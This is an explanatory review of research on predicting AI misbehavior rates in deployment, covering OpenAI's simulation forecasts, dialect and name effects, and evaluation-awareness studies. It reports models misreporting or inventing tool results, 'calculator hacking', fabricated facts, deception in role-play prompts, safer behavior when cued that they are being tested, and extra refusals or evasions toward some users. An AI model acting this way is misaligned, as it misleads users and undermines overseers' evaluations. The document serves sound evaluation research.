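| Rate per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate or invent tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2. The previous rate could not have shown this increase. For fabricated facts, however, the previous rate was much closer than the simulation's forecast, and the two categories almost cancel in the average score. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses the browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the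 predicted rate.

The second hypothesis was that the simulation's forecast rates would beat rates derived from Challenging Prompts. They did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirmation because they had corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes. They also corrected a mistyped GPT-5.2 rate for fabricated facts that had made the previous-rate method look worse than it was. Even before this correction, the simulation had not significantly beaten the previous-rate method (p = 0.20).

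A third hypothesis was that GPT-5.4 would not show any new kind of misaligned behavior in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies, and an automated search of some 700,000 production conversations found none. Calculator hacking had been new with GPT-5.1, and a search of the simulated replies would have caught it before that release. But the method can miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a random sample of one million. A random sample has the right mix of requests but contains very few of the rare cases, so evaluators who worry about those still have to search for them specifically.

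### Separating prefix error from environment error

A forecast can be wrong because the new model's users send different things from the old model's users. It can also be wrong because the simulation doesn't behave like the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

| | Prefixes from | Replies generated in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast | GPT-5.2's deployment | simulation |
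| Same-traffic simulation | GPT-5.4's deployment | simulation |
| Production rate | GPT-5.4's deployment | the real product |

GPT-5.4 wrote the replies in all three rows. The first two rows differ only in where the prefixes came from, and the researchers call the gap between them prefix error. The second and third rows use the same traffic and differ only in whether the model ran in the simulation or in ChatGPT itself. The researchers call this gap environment error.

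These two errors correspond to the two reasons why failure rates differ between populations. Let $D_{5.2}(h)$ and $D_{5.4}(h)$ be the shares of prefix $h$ in the two deployments, and let $p_{\text{sim}}(h)$ and $p_{\text{prod}}(h)$ be GPT-5.4's chance of failing on that prefix in the simulation and in production. The production rate minus the forecast is

$$\sum_h \big[D_{5.4}(h) - D_{5.2}(h)\big]\, p_{\text{sim}}(h) \;+\; \sum_h D_{5.4}(h)\, \big[p_{\text{prod}}(h) - p_{\text{sim}}(h)\big]$$

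The first sum gives the effect of changing the request mix while the conditional failure probability stays fixed, and the second gives the effect of changing that probability while the mix stays fixed. Williams and colleagues work with ratios, so their two errors multiply, but the logic is the same. The errors can point in opposite directions, and a forecast may then be accurate by luck.

The "mix" here includes more than users' requests, because a prefix from the middle of a conversation also contains the model's earlier replies. GPT-5.2 generated those replies in one set of prefixes and GPT-5.4 in the other, so prefix error includes any effect of the new model continuing from its predecessor's replies instead of its own.

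Most of the largest errors came from the environment. If the simulation had reproduced production perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. Prefix error can therefore explain a factor of at most 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, and the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was generating the simulated replies through a different system from the one that serves ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Tools are another likely cause, because a web search run weeks later returns different results.

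The modest prefix error is encouraging for forecasting a product's next release from the last release's traffic, but it is weaker evidence for the general claim that matching the mix is enough. The GPT-5.2 conversations ended on January 31 and the GPT-5.4 conversations began on March 12, so the study compared users of one product a few weeks apart. Their requests had hardly changed in ways that affected failure, so the study could not show how well the method works when requests change a great deal. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that it would still work after a sudden expansion in what a model can do.

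The environment error is a problem for the view in practice, though not for the argument behind it. The same prefixes failed at different rates in the simulation and in production, so the environment was an effect modifier in the loose sense. A defender can fairly answer that the simulation had not reproduced the full context. Search results are also part of $h$, and the fixed-model argument doesn't guarantee equal failure rates if they differ. But an evaluator who had matched the mix of conversations perfectly would still have underestimated calculator hacking at least eightfold, and could not have foreseen this from logs of what users typed.

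A further experiment supports the defender's answer. Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent. A session can involve hundreds of actions on files and networks, and an unreleased model that repeated them on real systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. They therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses. They gave this second model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

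They then showed a GPT-5.4 judge one real and one simulated continuation of the same session and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, which is almost exactly chance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions with all the extra material, its rates of misbehavior were similar to the real ones ("just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words). Rebuilding more of the context therefore removed most of the difference in conditional failure probability, as expected under the fixed-model argument. The test covered only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, and those may be easier to reproduce than others.

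Real conversations also preserve whether the context looks like a test, which a list of request types would miss. A handwritten coding exercise and a real coding request are the same type, but a model may behave better if it recognizes the exercise as an evaluation. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations as real use or evaluation. It labeled 5.4% of production conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 99% to 100% of conversations from conventional test suites. Explicit statements in the model's reasoning that someone was testing its alignment appeared in 0.018% of production conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, but in 27% of conversations in a set of tests for scheming. An evaluator who sampled real prefixes would closely match how test-like real contexts look, even without considering it.

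In the deployments, the rate of misbehavior in the typical category varied more from week to week under one model than it did between models. Shifts in what people asked for could have caused this, but so could OpenAI's changes to the standing instructions during the same weeks, and the weekly rates aren't enough to separate the two causes. If shifts in requests were the cause, using only the most recent prefixes should reduce the error. Williams and colleagues now think this might have been the better choice.

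### Older conversations and missing users

WildChat provides a harder test because its users differ more from those in production. It is a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehavior with those in production. The WildChat rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for rates from recent OpenAI traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

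The average error was only two fifths larger even though the users and the period were very different, which supports the view. A population can apparently change a lot without ruining the estimate, provided the conversations are real and nobody picked them for difficulty. Both averages include environment error, so we can't tell how much of the 2.44 came from the older prefixes alone.

The average also doesn't show where the method failed. Sheahan and Carroll ran a similar comparison with five models and singled out six categories they considered most relevant to agents (systems that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps), including lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. They report errors about 37 times larger in these six than in the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all eight deception categories,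 which include these six, so the exact size of the gap is doubtful. Forecasts for the six were also significantly worse on a separate score that allows for chance in rare events.

Poor overlap would explain the pattern. About two thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting. A model has few opportunities to misreport the results of long tasks if users rarely request them. However, the problem did not affect every agent-related category for every model. GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking about as often on WildChat conversations as in deployment.

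In their main study, Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. They excluded temporary chats, OpenAI's employees, ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, all traffic from the business API, and any conversation with an attached file. The production rates used to check the forecasts had the same gaps, so the forecasts could match those rates closely and still be wrong for business customers or people who upload documents. Business customers probably ask for different things, since coding made up a larger share of Anthropic's business traffic than of its consumer conversations. To apply the method to either group, an evaluator would need a sample of that group's conversations and, for business customers, also a simulation of the software through which they reach the model.

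## The view that the same request fails more often for some users and settings

A second view is that the probability of failure on a given type of request differs systematically between groups of users, and between tests and real use. If so, an evaluator who reweighted by request type alone would get the wrong failure rate, as in case B.

The evidence comes from studies that keep a question or task fixed and change who asks it, how they ask it, or where. The earliest studies used invented users, and later ones come closer to real use.

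### Invented biographies

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short biographies of imaginary users in front of multiple-choice questions. They tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. As a control, the models also answered every question with no biography. The researchers counted a response as a refusal if the model chose none of the options.

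Claude refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.61% in the control. It answered some of the same questions correctly for other users. In one refusal, it said that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". The other two models did not refuse these users more often: GPT-4 refused 0.03% of their questions, compared with 0.19% in the control, and Llama refused 1.83%, compared with 1.95%.

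On TruthfulQA, all three models gave fewer correct answers to less educated users and to non-native speakers. On SciQ, GPT-4's small decline was not statistically significant. Country of origin made essentially no difference to GPT-4's or Llama's accuracy when the biographies described highly educated people. All three models did worse on SciQ when the biographies described less educated people from the same countries.

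These results are now mostly of historical interest. The models are more than two years old, and people seldom give a chatbot their biography before asking a science question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the setup is unusual. They also warn that a language model wrote many of the biographies and may have turned them into caricatures, which could exaggerate the effect. They took the setup seriously because ChatGPT's memory feature stores personal details and can bring them into later conversations.

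The closest thing to a replication on newer models gave a more complicated result. In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) tested Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, small models from Google and Alibaba that anyone can download. They asked the models for a one-sentence response to each of 2,219 prompts taken from Wikipedia, on politics, religion, race and gender. In some versions the user introduced himself as a white, Black or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In others he gave no introduction but wrote the instruction in standard American English, in African American Vernacular English (AAVE, a variety spoken by many Black Americans) or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore.

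Qwen never refused. Gemma's refusal rate was 7.5 percentage points higher for the man who said he was Black than for the man who said he was white, and 1.8 points lower for the Singaporean. Of the 1,743 replies that Haq and Saldías counted as refusals, only 38 were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking the user to provide the full prompt.

Their counts also imply that much of the effect came from having an introduction at all. Gemma evaded about 4% of the prompts with no introduction, about 19% when the user introduced himself as white or Singaporean, and between 28% and 29% when he introduced himself as Black. Because the prompts were identical, stated race was an effect modifier for this model. When the user's dialect suggested he was Black but he didn't state his race, Gemma evaded only about 5% of the prompts. With Singlish, the rate was below 1%. Each dialect was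 represented by a single instruction, repeated for every prompt, so the low rate may be due to that one sentence and not to Singlish in general.

Outright refusals may be a fading problem in any case. *HealMed* (2026) reports how often models declined open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o declined none in English but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 declined 0.06% overall and none in Swahili, and Gemini-3-Flash declined none in any language. An evaluator who carried GPT-4o's pattern over to its successors would be adjusting for a variable that no longer mattered to refusals. (A model can of course answer every question and still be wrong more often in Swahili.)

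### The same questions in less fluent English

People reveal their background through their writing far more often than they state it. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, studied such writing using software that rewrites standard English as a learner might have written it. The rewritten versions imitated native speakers of eight languages, including Arabic and Spanish, all at the lowest of the three broad levels on the European proficiency scale.

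GPT-5.2 correctly answered 85.7% of the original questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, but between 68.8% (Arabic) and 73.7% (French) of the rewritten questions. Its failure rate roughly doubled, from 14.3% to between 26% and 31%, which is about the size of the language effect assumed in case B. Typing errors had a smaller effect, lowering the score on standard English to 80.8% at the highest error rate the researchers tested.

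It is doubtful that the rewritten questions kept their original meaning. Liu and colleagues chose the lowest level partly to make the effect as large as possible, and beginners lack the words for much of medicine or law. If the rewriting removed a distinction the answer depends on, no model could recover it. The scores give some support to this suspicion. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the two strongest models in the study, lost 12 to 18 points, while two much smaller models lost 10 to 22. A stronger model should handle clumsy grammar better, but it has no such advantage when information is missing.

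The models did react differently on another benchmark, IFEval, which checks whether replies obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. The rewriting lowered GPT-5.2's score from 0.78 to 0.64, but DeepSeek's only from 0.75 to 0.74. The rewritten instructions evidently still contained most of what DeepSeek needed, so this result is better evidence that fluency itself can change the failure rate, at least for GPT-5.2.

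In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) compiled 190,911 variants of real prompts asking for help with writing, in more and less fluent English, and collected replies from 34 open-weight models. Misspellings in a prompt did not reappear in the replies, but the models did mirror its vocabulary and rhetorical quality. The overall quality of the replies differed substantially between the least and most fluent prompts. A job applicant who asks for a cover letter in halting English may therefore get a weaker letter than a fluent applicant. This kind of failure is probably more common than a wrong answer on a medical exam.

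### Real accounts

None of these experiments involved a user. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 800 Americans, half ChatGPT users and half Gemini users, to paste the same 13 questions into their own accounts and send back the replies. The researchers compared these replies with repeated answers from the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in stateless tests, where the model receives each question without any earlier conversation.

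The replies from real accounts varied more. Nine of the questions asked for recommendations. When the question was about companies, the stateless model included Tesla in 93% of its replies, while the participants' accounts included it in 35%. This is a large change in behavior, but leaving Tesla off a list of companies is not a failure.

The other four questions came from benchmarks and had correct answers. Two were medical questions from MMLU and two were moral judgments from ETHICS. On one medical question, participants collectively received all four possible answers, including some that the stateless model never gave. This is closer to a finding about failure, but it comes from a set of only four questions. Wang and colleagues also deliberately picked questions on which the answers already varied in stateless tests, so the result can't show how often a typical question would be affected.

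The comparison also leaves two explanations open, because with one reply per person to each question, the extra spread looks much the same under both. The chat products may differ from the stateless test in the same way for everyone, for example through their standing instructions or access to web search. The setting would then be the modifier, and an evaluator could correct for it by testing the product itself. Alternatively, each person's history may push the answers in a different direction, in which case the evaluator would need to know something about the users.

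A larger test with simulated users gives some evidence that added history changes accuracy as well as wording. Wang and colleagues asked the models 514 MMLU questions as ten simulated users, each with either a made-up profile or past conversations from WildChat. Gemini scored lower for the simulated users than in any of its stateless runs. The scores also varied between simulated users by about as much as the 3.7 points separating the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. These figures are a rough guide at best, because a stranger's unrelated conversations may distract a model more than a user's own history would.

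### Real people with the same tasks

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to real use. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria chatted with a customer service agent for an imaginary online shop. The agent was GPT-4o, which could look up and change orders. Each participant did two harder and two easier tasks from a set of 18, such as exchanging a keyboard for one with clicky switches. A task succeeded only if the agent left the shop's database in exactly the right state and gave the customer all the required information.

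In the United States, the researchers compared white participants who said they mostly spoke Standard American English with Black participants who said they mostly spoke AAVE. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. The difference remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. It also grew with age:

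| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, AAVE | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 points |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 points |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 points |

The last AAVE figure comes from only 22 people, so the true gap among older users could be a good deal smaller or larger.

Differences between countries were not statistically significant. Among participants under 35, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time in India, 43.5% in Kenya and 43.7% in Nigeria, all between the rates for the two American groups of the same age. Country may still make a difference, because with about 40 people per group doing four tasks each, the study could easily have missed a gap of five percentage points.

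All participants drew from the same tasks, so a different mix of requests or topics can't explain the dialect gap. Suppose a shop measured failures only among the white participants, but half its later customers resembled the Black participants. Reweighting by task would leave the predicted failure rate at 49.4%, while the observed rates imply 55.0%.

The cause of the gap is much less clear. The agent received only what people typed, under user numbers instead of names, and was not given anyone's race, age or everyday dialect. If the fixed-model argument is right, whatever lowered the success rate must have reached the agent through those messages. But the two groups' conversations were similar on simple measures. Both averaged about 15 turns and 12 to 13 words per user message, and the share of polite messages was almost the same.

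The groups did differ in one kind of error. The agent took the right action with the wrong details in 39.0% of the AAVE speakers' tasks, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. The agent may have misread some of what the AAVE speakers wrote, or they may have given it the wrong details more often. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human users and attributed 62.2% of the failures to the user, 24.5% to the agent and 11.1% to both, but they don't report these figures separately by dialect. Some participants may also have misread the written instructions for their tasks, whereas real customers already know what they want.

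Dialect is therefore an effect modifier here, like nationality in the transplant example, but the study doesn't show that dialect causes the difference in failure rates. The study can't separate dialect from race, because it kept no Black participants who mostly spoke Standard American English and no white participants who mostly spoke AAVE.

An evaluator can still reweight by dialect if dialect is related to the cause of the errors in the same way in both populations, which was not true of the menu setting in the earlier example. But the developer would have to find out what in the messages led to the errors to fix the agent.

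Another limitation is that Seshadri and colleagues used an older agent, a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, because newer models may have seen the tasks in training. They caution that agents with different abilities may show different gaps.

### Changing only the name

If group membership mattered in itself, changing the user's apparent group but not the message should change how often the model fails. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) ran this test on real ChatGPT traffic in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*. The OpenAI researchers took the first message of each conversation and had the model answer it for users with different first names, chosen to be typical of women or men and of Asian, Black, Hispanic or white people. Names are a realistic cue because ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of conversations at the time.

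In one study, GPT-4o graded GPT-4o mini's replies to 100,000 random prompts on nine criteria, including accuracy and completeness. Average scores differed by less than 0.1% between men's and women's names, and by at most 0.15% between racial groups. None of these differences was statistically significant.

The researchers also looked for harmful stereotypes, such as advising Mary to become a nurse and John to become a doctor. After they subtracted the cases that reversed the stereotype, the overall rate was below 1 in 1,000 pairs of replies for every model. The highest rate for any type of request was above 2%, for GPT-3.5 Turbo when asked to write a story.

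Names did have small effects on style. When the grader compared two replies to see which used simpler language, it picked the one for the woman's name 52.1% of the time. People agreed with the grader only moderately on this point (a correlation of 0.48), so a reader might not notice any difference.

Several things could explain why names mattered much less than biographies. A name conveys less than a paragraph about a childhood in a small village. In part of the study, the name also appeared inside ChatGPT's standard wrapper for user profiles, which includes a statement that the profile is irrelevant to 99% of requests. Poole-Dayan and colleagues placed their biographies directly before the question, without such a statement. Training could be another reason, since developers can evidently use it to weaken a modifier that an earlier version of the model had. Across four models and a selection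 of tasks, Eloundou and colleagues found stereotypes 3 to 12 times more common before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards preferred replies.

The result is strong evidence about the effect of names but much weaker evidence about the people who have them. Every name came with the same message, so the experiment removed any differences in how groups write or what they write about, which Eloundou and colleagues list among its limitations. They also tested only the first message of each conversation, and only in English. GPT-4o did the grading, so an error it couldn't recognize would not have lowered the score.

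The name experiment does not contradict the shop experiment, because the dialect gap had to arise from what the participants typed, and the name experiment kept that constant. Together they suggest that evaluators should worry more about how a user writes than about the user's apparent identity. The comparison is loose, though, because one study graded single replies and the other scored whole conversations with an agent.

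### When the request looks like a test

An effect modifier can also be a feature of the setting, such as whether a request looks like a test. Evaluators usually measure failures in tests to estimate the rate in real use. If a model behaves differently when it appears to be under test, those estimates would be misleading for every kind of user. Models can often tell tests from real use, as GPT-5.2 did in OpenAI's study, but it remains to be shown that looking like a test changes how often the same request fails.

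Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues (2025), in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, tried to show this with 371 role-playing prompts, each of which puts the model in a situation where it can be honest or deceptive. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rewrite each prompt seven times in a more natural style. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, then picked the version that looked most like real use. Six models answered both the original and the rewritten prompts, and other models judged whether each reply was honest, deceptive or a refusal. The changes, in percentage points, were:

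| Model | Honest | Deceptive | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +16.7 | −39.1 | +22.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +13.2 | −35.6 | +22.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | +31.5 | −29.1 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.1 | −23.5 | +18.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +7.8 | −22.6 | +14.8 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +1.3 | −2.7 | +1.3 |

Deception fell significantly in every model except the smallest, GPT-OSS-20B. A test in the original style would greatly overstate how often these models deceive people.

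In at least one case, however, the rewriting changed the task as well as the style, turning a role-play into a request for advice. The original prompt tells the model to play an employee who wants to spread rumors about a rival called Emily, and a colleague then asks whether Emily has been missing deadlines. In the rewritten version, the user is competing with Emily and asks how to damage her reputation subtly. A model that lies in the original is playing its part as instructed, but in the rewrite a real person seems to want help harming someone, so refusing is the natural response. Xiong and colleagues nevertheless judged, after checking all 371 rewrites by hand, that they kept the original intent.

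The probe's scores raise a similar doubt. At its threshold, the probe classified 14.8% of the original prompts and 26.4% of the rewritten ones as real use. It would be surprising if such a modest increase in realism, without the change in the request, had reduced deception by 23 to 39 points in five models.

A cleaner comparison keeps the request the same and changes only a cue about the setting. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) reports how often four open-weight models refused harmful prompts in English and five Indian languages, with cues ranging from deployment to an explicit evaluation. The models refused more often under the explicit evaluation cue in all 24 combinations of model and language, by between 2.5 percentage points (Gemma-3-27B in Telugu) and 25.1 points (Qwen3-32B in Kannada). In all 24, they also refused more often when a cue about logging referred to evaluation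 than when it referred to monitoring. The models therefore seem to respond to signs of a test, not only to signs that someone is watching.

If failing to refuse a harmful request counts as a failure, Qwen3-32B failed 8.5% of the time in English under the evaluation cue and 19.1% under the deployment cue. In Kannada the rates were 11.1% and 36.2%. An evaluator who told the model it was being tested and used the result to predict the failure rate in deployment would underestimate that rate by more than half in English and more than two thirds in Kannada. Few evaluators tell the model so plainly that it is being tested, so the error from an ordinary test suite is probably smaller.

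The models were safer when told that they were under evaluation, whereas Xiong and colleagues found that test-like role-playing prompts produced more deception. Because these effects run in opposite directions, no single correction for "being tested" could fix both failure rates.

The same figures show that language can change the failure rate in opposite directions for different models. Under the deployment cue, Qwen3-32B refused 80.9% of harmful prompts in English and 63.8% in Kannada. Gemma-3-27B refused 71.9% in English and 93.0% in Kannada. Using Qwen's results to adjust Gemma's failure rate for Kannada speakers would make the estimate worse.

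### Which variables change failure

Only some of these studies measured failure. The first group below contains variables for which failures became significantly more common even though the request stayed the same. The second group contains variables that changed the replies in ways that aren't necessarily failures. For the third group, researchers looked for a difference in failure or quality and didn't find one.

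| Result | Variable | Where it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changed failure | Biography of a less educated, non-native speaker | Claude 3 Opus's refusals (Poole-Dayan and colleagues) |
| Changed failure | Stated race | Gemma-3-12B's evasions (Haq and Saldías) |
| Changed failure | Dialect and race together | GPT-4o as a shop's agent (Seshadri and colleagues) |
| Changed failure | An explicit evaluation cue | Four open-weight models' responses to harmful prompts (*Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*) |
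| Changed answers only | Using a personal account | Recommendations from ChatGPT and Gemini (Wang and colleagues) |
| Changed answers only | First name | Style of GPT-4o mini's replies (Eloundou and colleagues) |
| No detected effect | First name | Graded quality of GPT-4o mini's replies (Eloundou and colleagues) |
| No detected effect | Country | GPT-4o as a shop's agent (Seshadri and colleagues) |

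Fluency in English probably belongs in the first group, but the largest measured effect comes from rewritten questions that may have lost some of their meaning. The evidence from rewritten role-playing prompts is even weaker, because many may have become different requests. Personal accounts could move up to the first group if somebody repeated the experiment with a few hundred ordinary questions that have correct answers.

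The evidence for the two entries under "no detected effect" differs greatly in strength. The name experiment used 100,000 prompts, enough to reveal an average difference of a fraction of a percent if the grader could recognize it. The country comparison included only about 40 people in each country, so an evaluator who plans to apply one country's failure rate to another should treat the effect of country as unmeasured.

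## The view that the answer depends on how requests are described and failures compared

The two previous views disagree partly about words. Someone who wants to match the request mix treats the whole context as part of the request, so a user's language can change only which requests arrive. Someone who worries about dialect or fluency sorts requests by task and finds that the model fails at the same task more often for some people. Both can be right about the same data, because whether a variable is an effect modifier depends on how the evaluator sorts the requests and, in a comparison of two models, on how the evaluator measures the change.

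### What counts as the same request

In case B, where non-English requests fail twice as often, the overall failure rate rises from 1.76% in the source to 4.2% in the target. Reweighting the source's failure rates to the target's mix shows how much of this 2.44-point gap comes from the mix. The rest comes from a higher failure rate among requests of the same kind. The split depends on what the evaluator counts as a kind:

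| How the evaluator sorts requests | Gap due to the mix | Gap due to failure rates within each kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not at all | 0 | 2.44 points |
| By language | 0.64 points | 1.80 points |
| By type | 1.32 points | 1.12 points |
| By type and language | 2.44 points | 0 |

Every row describes the same requests and failures. Language is an effect modifier if the evaluator sorts requests only by type, and request type is one if the evaluator sorts them only by language. If the evaluator instead uses four categories that combine type and language, such as "non-English coding", the AI fails equally often within each category in both populations, and the whole gap in failure rates is covariate shift.

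An evaluator can always relabel a modifier in this way, but relabeling doesn't always help. Suppose a model fails more often in production than in tests. The evaluator could make "in production" part of the description and say that only the mix has changed, from 0% production requests to 100%. But the tests would then contain no production requests, so the evaluator couldn't use them to estimate the failure rate on those requests.

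### The price of a finer description

Even when the source contains every kind of request, finer categories leave fewer failures in each. With 10,000 source requests in case B, about 176 fail. Sorting them by type puts 88 failures in coding and 88 in lookups. Sorting by language as well leaves about 16 in non-English coding, so the estimated failure rate of 8% for that group has a margin of error of nearly 4 percentage points.

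The thousand combinations of type, language and experience mentioned earlier average ten requests and 0.18 failures each. Most would have no failures, but that is weak evidence of low risk, because ten requests without a failure are compatible with any failure rate up to about 26%.

The most detailed description of a request is the full text of the conversation, as in the fixed-model argument. With descriptions this detailed, hardly any of the target's categories occur in the source. An evaluator who has only counts of request types from the target can't replay its conversations, so they need categories broad enough to contain failures.

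### Differences hidden inside a request type

Broad categories can hide large differences in risk. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found such differences within categories far narrower than "coding". The researchers took word problems from GSM8K, a collection of school math questions, and turned them into templates, each with about 100,000 versions made by changing the names and numbers. Three small models answered each version many times, and the researchers counted a failure if a majority vote among the answers was wrong or tied.

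In some templates, most of the failures involved one particular number. One problem is to find how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue. The blue fraction was 2/7 in 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model. In one reply, the model correctly found 84 golf balls, then calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24. In a problem about sugar and water, 86% of the failures of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct involved the number 1 for the cups of water. The model tended to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily.

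Suppose the blue fraction has ten equally likely values. Problems that use 2/7 would then fail about 41 times as often as the others. If a new group of users asked about 2/7 twice as often, the template's failure rate would rise by 80%. An evaluator who sorted requests by template would conclude that the same request had become riskier, and would probably not think to check the fractions.

These are some of the most extreme cases. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and template with too few failures to study. They also used majority voting, which removes scattered errors, so single replies would probably show less concentration. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, the failures were spread fairly evenly over the possible names and numbers. The failure rates were also very low. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed about 25 times in 100,000 and Qwen about 61 times. A hospital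 that needs extreme reliability might care about the difference, but it would barely change a failure rate of 2.8%.

The concentration also means that rare failures can be measured with fewer model runs. Kim and colleagues sampled the risky versions more often, then weighted each result by its intended share of the problems divided by its share of the sample. In the best case, this matched the precision of even sampling with 156 times fewer runs. The calculation is ordinary reweighting from an artificial source population. It gives the right answer on average because the description includes every name and number, so a given version has the same chance of failure however often the researchers sample it.

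### Conversation topic and user group

An evaluator who wants a finer description of requests may learn more from what users have been talking about than from who they are. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) tested how earlier messages affect answers by adding questions to the end of existing conversations. It used 50 questions in each of five areas: benefits, medical care, law, politics and what salary to ask for. The conversations came from two research collections, PRISM, which has 8,011 conversations with people from 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset, which supplied 26,521 English conversations with participants in India and the United States.

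Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answered yes or no, or named a salary in dollars. Their answers differed very little between user groups. Where the largest gap between groups in recommended salary was statistically significant, it averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other areas, the models answered at most about two questions in 50 differently for the most distinct groups. However, the average recommended salary could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

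The researchers then tried to predict the answers from the users' characteristics and from features of the conversation such as topic, emotion, politeness and reading difficulty. Topic was generally the strongest predictor. Llama recommended higher salaries after conversations about luxury travel and lower ones after conversations about tight budgets or looking for work.

A comparison of pairs of PRISM users shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. The figures are the average differences between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two people:

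| | Same user group | Different user groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same topic | $1,483 | $1,508 |
| Different topics | $1,677 | $1,681 |

Two people from the same group who discussed the same topic received recommendations $1,483 apart on average. Changing the topic adds $173 to $194 to that difference, while changing the group adds only $4 to $25. PRISM's 22 topics therefore leave out most of what made the answers differ.

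Some of the difference between groups comes from the topics they discuss. Younger people talk about job searches more often, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found lower salary recommendations after such conversations. An evaluator who sorted requests only by the final question would see age as a modifier of the answer, while one who also recorded the topic would attribute part of the age gap to the mix of topics.

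The size of that part is less clear. Adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of users' characteristics by only about 15% on average, which is modest support for calling topics "proxies" for user groups. Topic may explain more of that influence than this figure suggests, because the regressions already included counts of words related to particular subjects.

Neplenbroek and colleagues measured the share of yes answers and the recommended salary, but did not mark any answer right or wrong. No single salary is correct, and more yes answers could mean either more errors or fewer. Some questions do have a correct answer, such as whether a landlord in Birmingham, Alabama, can make tenants give up their right to sue. If the model says yes to such a question after one conversation and no after another, one of those answers must be wrong. Somebody with a list of correct answers could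 use the same method to measure failure, but the published results show only that topic changes what the models answer.

### Differences and ratios between two models

For a single model, choosing between differences and ratios doesn't affect whether a variable is an effect modifier in the loose sense. If English and non-English coding requests fail equally often, the difference between their failure rates is zero and the ratio is one. The choice matters in the strict sense, when the evaluator asks whether changing the model helps some requests more than others.

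Suppose that a developer replaces the model in the worked example with one that halves the failure rate for both types of request.

| | Old model | New model | Reduction | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding | 4% | 2% | 2 points | 0.5 |
| Factual lookup | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 |
| All source requests | 1.6% | 0.8% | 0.8 points | 0.5 |
| All target requests | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.4 points | 0.5 |

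Request type modifies the effect if the developer measures it in percentage points, because coding improves four times as much as lookups. It does not modify the effect if the developer measures it as a ratio. In the earlier example of beginners and experienced programmers, the percentage-point reduction was the same for both groups and the ratio differed.

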